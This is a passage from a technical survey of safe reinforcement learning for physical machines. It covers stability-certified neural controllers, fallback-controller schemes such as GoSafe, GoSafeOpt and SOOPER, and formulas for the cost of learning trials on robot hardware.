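The best controller for a linear machine may be nonlinear, for instance if the machine's motor has limited output. The response Q can then be a neural network, but the network must be stable. Researchers usually require it to be contracting and Lipschitz. A system is contracting if any two runs with the same inputs but different starting states converge exponentially. It is Lipschitz if a change in its inputs changes its outputs by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

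*Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) uses a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) for the response. The REN's formulas turn any list of adjustable numbers into weights that meet both conditions. A very simple example is a memory that keeps a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) of its content at each step. This fraction is between 0 and 1 for every θ, so the memory always fades and a learning program can change θ freely.

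The method was tested on a simulated cart with a pole whose mass could be anything from 0.2 to 2 kilograms. The engineers' controller had to work for every mass in that range. A small-gain calculation then limited the network's gain, the most it could amplify a signal, to 60. For a network that acted directly on the state, the limit was about 6.

After 250 rounds of training, the average cost was within 0.55% of that of controllers designed for the known mass. Two other recurrent networks, which also responded only to surprises but had no gain limit, had costs 7.7% and 9.3% above that benchmark. A third produced unstable controllers. When the model is uncertain, a network that responds only to surprises must therefore also have its gain limited.

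Wang and Manchester also tried a reward that penalised only motor effort. Doing nothing and letting the pole fall would maximise this reward. Because the program searched only among stabilising controllers, it found one that balanced the pole with little effort, though the state could settle away from the target. This restriction protects against some badly chosen rewards, but it does not ensure that the machine does what the engineer intended.

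Wang and colleagues extended the method to linear machines with unmeasured states. They proved that, when the linear model is exact, any contracting and Lipschitz response makes the whole system contracting and Lipschitz. Conversely, every controller with this effect can be written as such a response. In simulation, they trained the network by random search, which changes all its weights at random and compares the resulting costs. Random search needs no gradients from the model, and every controller it tries keeps the machine stable.

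An older method moved the weights back into a stable set after each training step. With 140 neurons, it took about 37 seconds per round of training, compared with 0.18 seconds for the REN.

### Nonlinear machines

Barbara and colleagues asked how much of this holds when the machine is nonlinear. They assume that the engineers' controller already makes the system contracting and Lipschitz. The full guarantee still holds if the program measures the whole state and uses an exact model to predict each step from the latest measurement.

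If the program relies on an observer instead, disturbances can break the guarantee even though the model is exact. Their counterexample is a machine with a single state:

next x = 0.5|x| + u + w

The observer runs the same equation without w, and the learned response is 2.5 − 5 × surprise, or zero if that is positive. Under a constant disturbance of 2, runs from different starting states settle into different motions and never converge. Because of the absolute value, a command no longer moves the machine and its copy by the same amount, so the correction affects the next surprise.

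The motion still stays bounded. If the observer is contracting and Lipschitz and exactly reproduces the undisturbed machine, the disturbances limit the size of the observer's prediction errors, however strong the correction. The machine then stays in a tube around its undisturbed path, with a width proportional to the size of the disturbances. Within the tube, a small change in the disturbances may noticeably change the motion.

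The team tested the method on three simulated tasks, including a linear benchmark whose best controller lies very close to unstable ones. Each training run lasted 100 seconds. When the network acted on raw measurements, as in residual learning, some of the learned controllers seemed to work well for 100 seconds but became unstable in longer tests. The controllers that responded to surprises stayed stable in the longer tests, during and after training.

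In another task, a cart balanced a pole of uncertain mass. A conventional recurrent network that corrected the engineers' controller became unstable with light poles, while the surprise-based network with a gain limit was stable over the whole range of masses. A network that acted on raw measurements was also stable with a gain limit, but the limit had to be so strict that the network performed far worse.

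These comparisons support using surprises as the input. They are weaker evidence about learning by trial, because the program calculated how to improve the controller by differentiating through the simulator's equations. On a real machine, it would have to estimate this from noisy measurements.

### Separating size from direction

A network that sees only surprises may struggle to learn simple rules. For the balancing robot, even u = −x requires a whole series of weights on past surprises. Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, therefore let the network respond to the state as well, but only to choose the direction of the correction:

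correction = |M(surprises) + a(start)| × D(state)

Here M is a stable response to surprises, and a is a signal that depends on the starting state and dies away. D can be any neural network whose output has magnitude at most 1. D can reverse or reduce the correction but never enlarge it, so the correction stays bounded whatever D has learned. The method applies only to machines that are stable or that another controller has already stabilised.

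If the model is wrong, the gain of M must satisfy

gain of M < 1/(e × (g + 1))

where e is the gain of the model error and g is the gain of the stabilised machine. For the balancing robot with a true factor of 1.4, e is 0.2 and g is 3.3, so the limit is about 1.15. This is slightly stricter than the 1.5 from the calculation for q.

Without a model, the program cannot calculate surprises, so it drops M and uses only |a(start)| × D(state). The system is still stable, provided the machine was stable to begin with. But the correction fades during each trial, so the original controller must handle later disturbances largely on its own.

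In the experiment, two simulated vehicles had to pass through a narrow gap and reach opposite sides. The original controller was stable and brought both to their targets, but did not avoid collisions. The learned controllers performed about as well as an ordinary neural network, even when the vehicles' starting areas were swapped. A version that responded only to surprises did much worse in the swapped test. The stability guarantee does not rule out collisions, and the controllers learned to avoid them because the reward penalised them.

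### Starting from a controller that works only nearby

All these nonlinear methods assume stability over the whole range of states, but many robots start with a linear controller that works only near one operating point. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback* (Furieri, 2026) builds on such a controller to define a family of controllers that all bring the machine back to the operating point exponentially fast from nearby states. The family includes every sufficiently smooth controller that does this. The method assumes that the program measures the full state and has the machine's equations, and Furieri leaves model error to future work.

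The guarantee does not specify how near is near enough. Suppose the balancing robot's program learns the correction 50x³. Without disturbances, the robot follows

next x = 0.5x + 50x³

Close to upright, the cubic term is negligible and the lean halves at each step, so the controller is locally stable. But a robot released at a lean of 0.11 falls within five steps, whereas the original controller would have brought it back from anywhere within the limit. Learning can therefore shrink the safe region drastically without violating the guarantee. Furieri suggests combining the method with separate techniques that estimate and enlarge this region.

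In simulation, the program had to move a cart to a target while keeping the tip of the cart's pendulum away from two obstacles. The comparison was small, with five training runs for each type of controller. The new family of controllers reached a lower cost in fewer training rounds than two ordinary networks that corrected the same linear controller. One of these networks became unstable and failed in one run, and its cost rose sharply in two other runs.

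### Choosing among certified gains

A program can also learn which of several existing controllers to use at each moment, as in the 2002 method of Perkins and Barto. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a quadcopter that must fly to a point and hover there. The program chooses from a table of gains, each of which stabilises the quadcopter according to its equations. A neural network estimates the long-term reward of each choice.

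They compared the learned rule with three more random ones, in 40 runs of ten seconds each:

| How the program chose gains | Average reward | Average number of switches | Largest pitch angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned rule | −1,873 | 27 | 18.0° |
| 10% random choices | −1,914 | 206 | 18.0° |
| 30% random choices | −2,143 | 515 | 18.3° |
| All random choices | −2,353 | 987 | 18.8° |

None of the 160 runs ended unsafely. Learning improved the reward and greatly reduced switching, while the largest pitch angle hardly changed. The text describes all the results as simulations, although some figure captions refer to a "physical evaluation". A few dozen runs without a failure can rule out only fairly high failure rates.

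The safety proof also does not cover switching between sets of gains. Tsai and colleagues show that each set is stable on its own, but they measure distance from the desired motion differently for each set, and staying within bounds by one measure does not guarantee staying within them by another.

Switching between two stable controllers can make a machine unstable. For example, suppose a machine's state consists of two numbers. Controller A replaces the first number with twice the second and sets the second to zero. Controller B replaces the second number with twice the first and sets the first to zero. Either controller alone brings the machine to rest within two steps. But if the machine starts at (1, 0), B takes it to (0, 2) and A then takes it to (4, 0). If the controllers keep alternating, the state grows fourfold every two steps.

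One remedy is a single measure that shrinks under every controller in the table. For the balancing robot, this measure is the size of its lean, so its program can safely switch among gains from 0.3 to 2.1 at every step. Another remedy is to keep each controller running long enough before switching. Tsai and colleagues impose a minimum holding time, but it can hardly have applied to the random rule, which switched 987 times in about 1,000 time steps. The simulated quadcopter survived this switching, which suggests but does not prove that its gains are compatible.

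### What a hardware test would need

The experiments with neural responses, size-and-direction controllers, local controllers and certified gains all took place in simulation. Wang and colleagues say only that their method is potentially suitable for learning on hardware, though they note that engineers have used the linear Youla parameterisation in many applications.

According to Barbara and colleagues, the method in practice requires a good observer, and therefore a good model. It also requires a tight bound on how strongly corrections feed back into surprises, which is hard to obtain for a complex robot. If the bound is too low, the program may try an unstable controller, and if it is too high, the network has little room to improve on the original controller. For the balancing robot, an engineer would limit q to 1.5 if the true factor could be as high as 1.4, but to 0.25 if it could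 be as high as 1.6.

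## Exploring with a safe controller held in reserve

The limits on q had to be strict because nothing would stop the fall if the program tried an unstable value. They can be looser with a fallback controller, a safe controller that takes over when a trial comes near a limit. The program may then try behaviour whose safety is still uncertain. The engineer or the program must instead certify that, at every moment of the trial, the fallback can still keep the machine within its limits.

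Exploring with a safe controller in reserve combines the two routes. Engineers can design the fallback controller by analysis, as in controller-based reinforcement learning, while the program explores and learns from data, as in constrained exploration. The fallback controller replaces the program's commands entirely, often until the trial ends, whereas a safety filter changes individual commands as little as possible.

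### When to switch

On the balancing robot, u = −0.7x can serve as the fallback, since it keeps the robot within its limit from any lean up to 1. Suppose the program has to test gains between 0 and 0.4. Some of these may be unsafe, but all are known to change the lean by at most 0.3 per step. The program can therefore test any of them while the lean is at most 0.7, and must switch to the fallback as soon as it measures a larger lean.

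With a gain of 0 and no disturbances, a robot released at a lean of 0.5 reaches 0.6 after one step and 0.72 after two. The fallback then prevents a fall by taking over and reducing the lean to 0.36 and then 0.18.

The rule works only with frequent measurements. If the program measured the lean at every second step, the lean could change by 0.6 between measurements. The program would then have to switch at 0.4, so it could not start this trial. The rule also requires knowing the rescue region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. With the weak motor described earlier, this region ends at a lean of 0.75 instead of 1, and the program would have to switch at 0.45. Any delay in sending the new command lowers the threshold further, because the old command keeps acting in the meantime.

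The program can switch to the safe controller even when the tested controller is safe. For example, a gain of 0.3 is just safe, but under a steady push of 0.1 the lean grows from 0.5 to more than 0.7 by the fifth step. The program would stop the trial, although the lean would never have passed 1.

### Early backup controllers

The idea of a learned rescue region goes back at least to *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), in which Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues studied the control of industrial plants at Siemens. They called a state supercritical if no controller starting there can guarantee that damage will be avoided. A state is critical if a rescue is still possible but at least one available command would cause damage or make damage unavoidable. A backup controller must lead the plant from critical states back to safe ones.

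Their test case was a simple simulated gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but above half of the maximum fuel level, a humming builds up in the combustion chamber. The program had to keep the reward above −1, the threshold for damage. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming level of 2, the reward is high, at 3.1, but it will fall below −1 at the fourth step even if the program cuts the fuel as fast as it can. The program therefore estimated, before each command, the lowest reward that would follow if the backup controller took over immediately afterwards.

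In one experiment, the backup was a hand-written rule that represented an existing plant controller. In another, the program learned the backup from 324 recorded steps of a teacher. Exploration caused no damage in either case, but the learned backup was less safe, so the program rejected more commands and explored a smaller area.

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) describes a way to improve a working but mediocre controller while keeping the original as a backup. The program first imitated this controller and then added small random changes to its commands. Whenever the machine reached a state that was not close to any stored one, the original controller took over until the machine was back in familiar states.

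This trigger is weaker than the one for the turbine because it detects that a state is unfamiliar, but not whether the original controller can recover from it. García and Fernández acknowledge that only the imitation stage is completely safe. They recommend starting with tiny random changes and increasing them until the controller is good enough or the damage becomes too great. This approach is hardly workable on a real helicopter, though it is workable for their simulated tasks, such as parking a car or hovering a helicopter.

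### Crossing an unsafe gap

SafeOpt cannot cross a band of unsafe settings. For example, a flexible robot arm might work well with low or high gains but vibrate dangerously in between. If SafeOpt starts with low gains, it will never reach the high ones.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, used a fallback to jump over such gaps. Their method has three stages:

1. From the usual starting state, tune the settings with SafeOpt until it can neither enlarge the safe set nor find better settings.
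2. Run safe trials from other starting states, to learn which controllers can rescue the machine from which states.
3. Try settings outside the safe set and monitor the state. If the machine reaches the edge of the rescue region, switch to a controller that is safe from there.

To build the rescue region, the program extends SafeOpt's slope rule from settings to states. A result for setting a from state x certifies setting a′ from state x′ if

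low(a, x) − L|a − a′| − M(|x − x′| + μ) ≥ 0

low and L mean the same as in SafeOpt, and M is a slope bound for the starting state. The program rounds states to a grid, and μ accounts for the rounding error.

If a trial in the third stage finishes without a switch to the fallback, the new setting is safe, even if every setting between it and the old safe set is unsafe. The program adds it to the safe set and returns to the first stage to explore around it. If a switch occurs, the program records the setting as stopped and may try it again after the rescue region has grown. The second stage comes before the third because a small rescue region would force the program to stop many harmless trials.

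GoSafe can still miss the best controller. That controller may be safe but take the machine through states outside the largest rescue region that GoSafe can learn, in which case GoSafe would stop every trial of it.

#### The pendulum experiment

Baumann and colleagues tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, the rod on a rotating arm described earlier. The program tuned two gains, one for the rod's angle and one for the arm's, and both angles had to stay within 90 degrees of their central positions. It received 50 measurements per second, compared with the 1,000 typical in robotics.

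The program spent 20 trials on the first stage, which is ordinary SafeOpt, and 100 on the second. In the third stage, the fallback ended most trials early, but the program eventually found a second safe region. It then ran more SafeOpt trials there and found gains that earned a slightly higher reward than the best in the first region. The team ran the whole procedure several times, and the rod never fell.

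For comparison, the team used a method that discourages trials that are likely to fail but still allows them. It found a similar optimum in 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but 10 and 7 of those trials failed, more than a third in each run. The comparison is not quite even, because the team set this method to assume a smoother relation between gains and results to speed up exploration.

On this pendulum, GoSafe needed about a hundred extra trials to avoid seven to ten falls, and its reward was only slightly higher than SafeOpt's. The extra trials are worthwhile if a fall would break the machine, but not if someone can simply lift the rod again. The experiment is better evidence for the switching than for the theorem, because the team used a constant for the caution factor β, which the proof does not allow. The proof did not cover the drone flights either.

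### Collecting rescue states for free

The second stage of GoSafe takes many trials, and its grid becomes unmanageable for machines with more than about three state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) removes both the stage and the grid. It uses the fact that a safe trial shows its controller is safe from every state the machine passed through. If a robot passes through a lean of 0.25 on its way to upright, the same controller would also be safe if it took over at 0.25. The program therefore stores each visited state along with the controller that was running.

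During a risky trial, the program may continue at state x as long as it has stored a controller a and a state x′ with

low(a) ≥ M(|x − x′| + Ξ)

where Ξ is the farthest that the machine can move before the next measurement. If no stored pair meets this condition, the program switches to the stored controller with the largest remaining margin.

For the balancing robot in a quiet room, the safety function can be its smallest distance from the limit, so that M = 1. In a safe trial with a gain of 0.7, the robot started at a lean of 0.5 and passed through 0.25 and 0.125. Its smallest distance from the limit was 0.5, and the program's lower bound on that distance is 0.45. With Ξ = 0.3, a risky trial may continue while the lean is within 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.15 of a stored lean. If the program tests a gain of 0 from a lean of 0.5, it continues at 0.6 but switches to the stored gain at 0.72, which is 0.22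 from the nearest stored lean. The stored gain is still certain to keep the robot at least 0.45 − 0.22 = 0.23 from its limit.

The guarantee requires everything SafeOpt requires, plus a correct M and a correct Ξ. It also assumes the machine is deterministic apart from measurement noise, so it does not cover a gust of wind during the rescue. Sukhija and colleagues suggest estimating Ξ from a simulator or from careful trials with the starting controller, but concede that this can be hard. Trials with the starting controller may underestimate Ξ, because a cautious controller moves the machine less than an aggressive one.

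GoSafeOpt and SafeOpt each tuned two controller parameters on a simulated Franka robot arm with six state variables. Over 20 runs of 200 trials each, SafeOpt barely improved on its starting controller because its safe region contained nothing much better. GoSafeOpt found a separate safe region and came very close to the best controller found by exhaustive search. On average, 99.9% of its trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The few failures happened during GoSafeOpt's ordinary SafeOpt steps, not during the risky trials that had a backup controller.

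On a real Franka arm, the program tuned three gains while the hand followed a path near a wall. The arm measured its state 250 times per second, and the program checked the switching condition 100 times per second. In three runs of 50 trials each, the arm never broke its safety limit. The program ended with gains 20% above the manufacturer's in two directions, and the arm followed the path more accurately. A version of SafeOpt for larger problems was equally safe but found a worse controller. But the team could not show that this task has separate safe regions. The risky trials may only have let the program reach settings sooner than SafeOpt would have.

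Both GoSafe methods work only for limits that must hold at every moment. A cap on accumulated cost needs a different rule, because the risky part of a trial and the rescue can each stay within the budget while their sum exceeds it. For example, if the budget is 1.0 and each part adds 0.6, the total is 1.2.

### Keeping enough of the budget for a rescue

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, handles this case. Its fallback is the cautious controller that the program has from the start, called the prior controller. Before each command, the program checks whether

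cost so far + γᵗ × Q < d

where d is the budget and t is the number of steps so far. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later costs count less, including those in the cost so far. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the machine carries out the learner's command and the prior controller takes over immediately afterwards. If the condition fails, the prior controller takes over.

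Instead of searching for the worst plausible model, the program uses its average model and adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain:

Q = expected sum of γʲ × (cost + λ × uncertainty), for steps j = 0, 1, 2, …

Suppose the budget is 1.0, the trial has already accumulated a cost of 0.3, and γ is 0.9. Two steps have passed, so γᵗ is 0.81. For the next command, the model predicts a future cost of 0.5, and the penalty for uncertainty adds another 0.5. The discounted estimate is 0.81, which brings the total to 1.11. This exceeds the budget, so the prior controller takes over. After several more trials have improved the model, the penalty in the same situation is only 0.17. The discounted estimate falls to 0.54 and the total to 0.84, so the machine may carry out the command.

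A command that passes the check leaves enough of the budget, on average, for a rescue at the next step. Once the prior controller takes over, it stays in control until the trial ends. The proof depends on this because Q is calculated as if the learner never regains control. Since the check happens during the trial, the program can start a controller that it could not have certified as a whole in advance.

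The proof uses a large value of λ, which contains the factor γ(1 + √n)/(1 − γ), where n is the number of state variables. For γ = 0.99 and n = 4, this factor alone is 297. Discounting also weakens the guarantee for long trials, since with γ = 0.99 a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as the same collision at the start. The experiments measured the undiscounted cost, which the theorem does not cover.

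#### Learning to do without the fallback

The program trains the learner mostly on trials simulated with its own model. A simulated trial ends as soon as the check fails, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior controller would earn from there. This trains the learner to avoid switching to the prior controller whenever it can safely earn more reward by itself. The program needed the prior controller less and less often under this rule. Costs stayed high when the team removed the rule in two simulated tasks.

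The learner also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. It therefore explores while pursuing reward, whereas several earlier methods first explore without regard to reward and may perform badly during that phase. Under their assumptions, Wendl and colleagues prove a bound on the total reward lost during learning relative to the best safe controller. The bound is proportional to a measure of how hard the machine is to learn, times the square root of the number of trials. If this measure grows slowly enough, the average loss per trial approaches zero.

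### Simulated tasks and a race car

The team compared SOOPER with three other methods on five simulated tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart and driving a race car. All methods started from the same prior controllers, which the team had trained in simulators with different physics, such as a different pole length. SOOPER stayed within the cost budget throughout learning on every task. On each task, it performed at least as well as any other method that stayed within the budget. These costs are averages over 128 trials, so individual trials may have exceeded the budget.

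The prior controller also helped the program learn faster. In one task, a simulated robot had to find a goal half as large as the one its prior controller had been trained on. With a simple braking rule as the fallback instead, the robot stayed within the budget but learned more slowly. Programs starting from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 trials, whichever fallback they used.

The hardware test resembled the race-car experiment by Vignola and colleagues. The car again received 60 commands per second, but this time there were three tyres in front of the goal. The prior controller came from a simulator based on the car's equations of motion. In five repetitions, the car satisfied the cost constraint throughout learning and ended with about twice the prior controller's reward.

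The constraint again weighted collisions by the car's kinetic energy, so it did not rule out gentle contact with the tyres. The program estimated its uncertainty from how much the predictions of several neural networks differed. The proof assumes that the real machine's behaviour stays within the model's error band, and nobody can verify this for such networks.

### Other rules for switching

SOOPER and GoSafeOpt belong to a larger family of methods that differ mainly in what triggers the fallback. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, trace part of this family to the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor hands control from an unverified controller to a certified one when it predicts a loss of safety. They also describe two learning methods from 2021, Recovery RL and SAILR:

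| Method | The fallback takes over when |
| --- | --- |
| GoSafeOpt | No stored rescue state is close enough |
| SOOPER | Cost so far plus the pessimistic estimate reaches the budget |
| Recovery RL | The estimated chance of a future violation passes a threshold |
| SAILR | The proposed command has a clearly higher estimated cost than the fallback's command |

Recovery RL must first learn its estimate from examples of violations. These are easy to collect in a simulator, but collecting them on hardware requires letting the machine fail.

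Some recent methods apply the idea to other goals. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) describes a planner that commits to a short exploratory movement only if a valid backup can take over at its end and the movement fits within a separate budget for the cost of exploring. Otherwise, the machine follows the backup.

Malaniya and colleagues use a fallback after training has ended. At each step, their program uses a learned controller's estimate of future reward and a random number to choose between that controller and a fallback known to reach the goal. They prove that the combination also reaches the goal and stays there if the fallback meets certain conditions, and they test it in four simulated environments. The method does not detect or prevent constraint violations on the way to the goal, so the balancing robot could hit the floor before the fallback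 brings it upright.

### How far to trust the prior controller

SOOPER's prior controllers came from simulators or recorded data, not from engineering analysis. The method can therefore be used on machines that are too complicated to analyse, but the case for a controller's safety then depends on the simulator or the data.

The safety proof requires that the true machine be among the plausible models and that the prior controller stay within the budget from the usual starting states under all of them. The prior controller need not be able to rescue the machine from every state, because the program checks the cost of a rescue before each command. Wendl and colleagues also assume that, from every state, the prior controller incurs no more cost than the best safe controller. This assumption may not hold in practice, since a controller trained on slow driving may behave badly when it takes over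 a fast car, but the safety argument does not appear to use it.

With a simulator, the set of plausible models consists of the simulated machine and every model within an assumed distance of it. If this distance is too small, the prior controller itself may be unsafe. Suppose the balancing robot's simulator covers factors from 1.1 to 1.25, and training produces the controller u = −0.35x, which is safe for every factor in that range. If the true factor is 1.4, the lean grows by 5% per step under this controller, even without a disturbance, so switching to it does not keep the robot from falling.

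The same mistake can also affect the switching rule. If the program's model underestimates how fast the robot falls, the program also underestimates the risk of continuing and may switch to the safe controller too late. The two layers of protection can therefore fail together. New data may correct the model, but the robot may fall before the program has collected that data.

In a second experiment on the race car, the team trained the prior controller on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within the budget. But the team had collected these data with the simulator-trained controller, so the first real drive still depended on the simulator.

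Analysis depends on a model too, and u = −0.35x would be just as unsafe if an engineer had derived it for the same range of factors. But the engineer can calculate that this controller stops being safe at a factor of 1.25. For a neural network trained in a simulator, a team can usually only test a sample of conditions.

In one simulated task, the team tried three prior controllers with different levels of caution, and the program stayed within the budget and reached similar performance with all three. It also stayed within the budget in every simulated task when the team disturbed the commands by up to an eighth of their full range, although the prior controllers had been trained without such disturbances. These results are reassuring, but in each case the prior controller was already cautious enough.

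Even with a sound prior controller, the guarantee applies only to the average cost of a trial. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work both limits that must hold with high probability in particular states and machines that learn continuously and cannot be reset between trials.

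## The cost of trials on hardware

When a robot falls at the end of a trial, someone has to pick it up, check it for damage and put it back in place before the next trial can start. Trials therefore take more time and work than the runs themselves. The 30 drone flights that Berkenkamp and colleagues scored lasted five seconds each, or two and a half minutes in total, but the drone also had to return to its starting point each time, and every flight added some wear.

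### A formula for the cost

The expected cost of one trial is

cost = M × (running time + reset time) + H × supervised time + W + p × F

M is the hourly cost of the machine and its workspace, H is the hourly pay of the person who watches it, and W is the wear from one trial. The last term is the probability p of a failure times its extra cost F, which covers repairs and lost working time.

Suppose a trial of the balancing robot lasts 10 seconds and a reset takes 50. The robot and its workspace cost $12 an hour, a technician who watches throughout costs $48 an hour, and wear costs 10 cents per trial. A trial without a fall then costs $1.10, of which 80 cents is supervision. If one trial in 50 ends in a fall that costs $200, falls add $4 to the expected cost of each trial. If the technician can stand the robot up again at a cost of $5, falls add only 10 cents. Avoiding falls is therefore the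 main way to save money when a fall costs $200, but it saves little when a fall costs $5. Where a failure could injure someone, no figure for the cost of failure, F, is adequate, and the designer should instead set a limit on its probability, p.

A project also needs trials for two purposes. In learning trials, the program explores and changes the controller. In checking trials, the team runs the finished controller unchanged to find out how reliable it is. With c for the cost of an ordinary trial, the total is

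total = N_learn × (c + p_learn × F) + N_check × (c + p_check × F)

The probability of failure during training can differ widely from that of the finished controller, since exploration may cause failures that the finished controller avoids. Published training times usually cover only the learning trials. For instance, the three hours that Johannink and colleagues reported for block insertion do not include the 20 checks of each controller in each condition.

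### Fewer experiments on a slow machine

Some machines take minutes to respond to a new setting, so the number of trials largely determines how long learning takes. In *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025) used a program to tune the heat pump that cools the cabin of an electric vehicle. The program adjusted a single setting, which determines how far the system cools its refrigerant below the condensing temperature. It had to find the most efficient value without letting the pressure after the compressor exceed 21 bar.

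Each experiment took about 300 seconds. The program waited until the measured value had stayed within half a degree of the target for two minutes, then averaged the reward over another minute.

The program starts from one setting engineers know is safe and tries half a degree more and half a degree less, to learn which direction raises the pressure. A Gaussian process then predicts the reward of other settings. Among those that might still be the best, the program picks the one with the most uncertain reward. If that setting is closer to the pressure limit than any tried before, the program takes only a short step towards it, and the steps get shorter as the pressure rises.

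In simulation, the search took 18 experiments, or 1.5 hours. A random search took 25 experiments (2.08 hours), and a search that always tested the most uncertain setting took 22 (1.83 hours). Both of these exceeded the pressure limit. The cautious search was faster partly because the other two searched from 3 to 40 degrees and used some of their experiments on settings above 25 degrees, all of which exceeded the limit.

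In the first test on a real vehicle in a climate chamber, the program tried eight settings, which would take about 40 minutes at the same pace. It stayed within the limit and came within 2% of the best possible reward. The team determined that best reward by measuring a whole sweep of settings, which is the work the method is meant to avoid. The result applies to only one combination of air temperature and humidity. Covering ten temperatures and five humidities would take 50 such searches, or about 33 hours.

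### Less supervision

Supervision was the largest part of the ordinary cost in the balancing-robot example. In HIL-SERL, a 2025 method for robot arms, a person watches the whole of training and takes over when the arm gets stuck or is about to hit something. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced these interventions with automatic ones based on a single recorded demonstration:

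- If the hand strays more than 2 centimetres from the current stretch of the recorded path, the program moves it back to the path.
- If the hand makes no progress for 20 steps near the object, the program moves it to a recovery point and replays part of the demonstration.
- Once the arm has completed the task with fewer than ten interventions in one attempt, the program stops intervening.

Two real arms learned six tasks in this way, such as plugging in a USB connector, hanging up a spoon and pulling open a drawer with a hook. Training took between 8 and 45 minutes per task, and 154 minutes for all six. HIL-SERL took between 6 and 70 minutes per task, and 237 minutes in total. These are the shortest training times after which the arm succeeded in 50 out of 50 checks. An older method without interventions, which started from 20 demonstrations and trained for as long as the new method, succeeded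 in 20 of 50 checks on one task, 6 on another and none on the other four.

With the new method, people still annotated the rewards by hand. The checks also take time. If one attempt and its reset took ten seconds, 50 checks would take over eight minutes, which is longer than the training for the two quickest tasks. The comparison measures task success, not safety. The recorded path avoids obstacles, so staying near it should prevent many collisions, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one recording is not enough for tasks that can go wrong in many ways.

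### Moving the learning trials into a simulator

A failure in a simulator damages no hardware, so a program can run far more trials. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers in simulation under safety constraints and then ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone without further training.

At each step, ordinary learning proposes a change to the network's weights. The program then makes the closest change that satisfies

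αV + slope × change + (β/2) × |change|² ≤ 0

Here V is the expected safety cost minus its limit, so it is negative when the controller meets the constraint. The slope is how V changes with the weights. The program estimates both from simulated trials. A larger α lets each change use up more of the remaining margin, and a larger β keeps the changes small. If the controller already breaks the constraint, the program allows only changes that should reduce V.

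Training took between 520 and 790 million simulated steps per task. The humanoid's controller sends 50 commands per second, so learning to squat took the equivalent of 137 days of continuous movement, and learning to crawl took 183. The drone receives 100 commands per second, so its training took the equivalent of 91 days.

The constrained controllers exceeded the limits much less often than controllers trained the ordinary way with the same reward. In the squatting task, adding a penalty for unsafe states worked about as well, but only when the penalty was the right size. That size varies from task to task, and the team saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

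The safety target for the humanoid still allowed a violation in one ten-second episode out of ten, and the theory does not guarantee even this rate. Because the program discounts later violations, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 300% on the violation rate for the squatting task, and a bound above 100% excludes no possible rate. Mestres and colleagues also note that their experiments used fewer simulated trials per update than the theorem requires.

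On hardware, the humanoid squatted and crawled, and the drone avoided two approaching obstacles. These demonstrations show that the controllers can transfer to real robots, but not how often they fail. The air hockey arm transferred badly and needed 24 hours of further training on the real table. Simulation can replace many or all of the learning trials, but the team still has to check the result on the real machine.

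### Tens of trials or thousands of samples

The table compares the hardware costs of learning. A dash means that the study measured success at the task instead of safety violations.

| Approach | What the program learns | Adjustable numbers | Learning on hardware | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained exploration | Drone gains (Berkenkamp and colleagues) | 2 | 30 trials | 0 |
| Constrained exploration | Heat pump setting (Garg and colleagues) | 1 | 8 trials | 0 |
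| Constrained exploration with a fallback | Pendulum gains (Baumann and colleagues) | 2 | At least 120 trials | 0 |
| Search that tolerates failures | Pendulum gains (Baumann and colleagues) | 2 | 28 and 18 trials | 10 and 7 |
| Learned correction to a fixed controller | Block insertion (Johannink and colleagues) | Neural network | 8,000 samples, 3 hours | – |
| Guidance from one demonstration | Six arm tasks (Liu and colleagues) | Over 65,000 | 8 to 45 minutes each | – |
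| Constrained training in simulation | Humanoid squatting (Mestres and colleagues) | Over 160,000 | None | 0 |

Other recent results on real robots fall in the same range. In 2026, the four-legged Open Ant learned to walk in about an hour, and the race car of Vignola and colleagues learned from seven minutes of recorded driving and 75 further trials. The table leaves out methods that preserve stability through the controller's structure, because their experiments took place in simulation.

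The table counts some data in trials and some in samples, which makes two gains appear to need far less data than a neural network. A trial contains hundreds of samples, each a single time step. The drone's 30 flights, at 350 time steps each, contained 10,500 samples, more than the 8,000 for block insertion. However, the drone needed two and a half minutes of running time, while the arm needed three hours.

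The two programs also use their data differently. The drone program reduces each flight to a single score, which directly measures how well a pair of gains works. Engineers have already decided that the drone should respond to its position and speed, so the program only has to choose how strongly it responds to each. If the score varies smoothly with the two gains, a few dozen flights are enough to learn how it depends on them.

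The arm's network must choose a correction for every situation it may encounter. It learns from single steps, and the reward for one step is a poor indicator of whether the whole attempt will succeed. The program must therefore learn to predict future rewards while the behaviour that produces them keeps changing.

The number of weights is not a good guide to how much training a robot needs on hardware either, and the information available at the start can matter more. A network with over 65,000 weights learned to insert a plug in eight minutes, using a demonstration to keep the arm close to a solution. The block-insertion arm solved an easier version of its task in under 1,000 steps when it started from a controller trained in simulation.

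Assumptions affect the count too. Overly cautious ones add trials, as the steep slope bound did for the balancing robot.

### When caution pays for itself

The pendulum experiment by Baumann and colleagues allows a rough estimate of when such extra trials are worth their cost. Their cautious method used at least 120 trials and had no failures. The failure-tolerant method found a similar controller after an average of 23 trials, with 8.5 failures. If an ordinary trial costs c under both methods and a failure adds F, caution is cheaper when

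120c < 23c + 8.5F

F > 97c / 8.5 ≈ 11.4c

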